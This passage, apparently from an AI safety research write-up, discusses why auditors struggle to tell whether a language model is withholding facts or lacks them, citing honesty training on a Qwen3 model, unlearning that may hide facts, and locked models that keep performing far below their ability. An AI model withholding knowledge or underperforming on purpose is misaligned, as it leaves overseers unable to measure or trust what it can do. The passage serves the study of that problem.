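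A null result is also hard to interpret when the model may not have the knowledge. For 27% of the facts, even after honesty training, the smaller Qwen3 model either never revealed the fact or contradicted it more often than it stated it. It may still have been withholding some of these facts, but they came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so Qwen3 may never have learned them.

Further training does not remove this doubt. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. To bring out a hidden ability, the auditor needs good examples or at least some correct attempts to reward. The auditor may have neither when the skill exceeds their own, and Greenblatt's locked models show that training on weak examples can then leave a model performing far below its ability.
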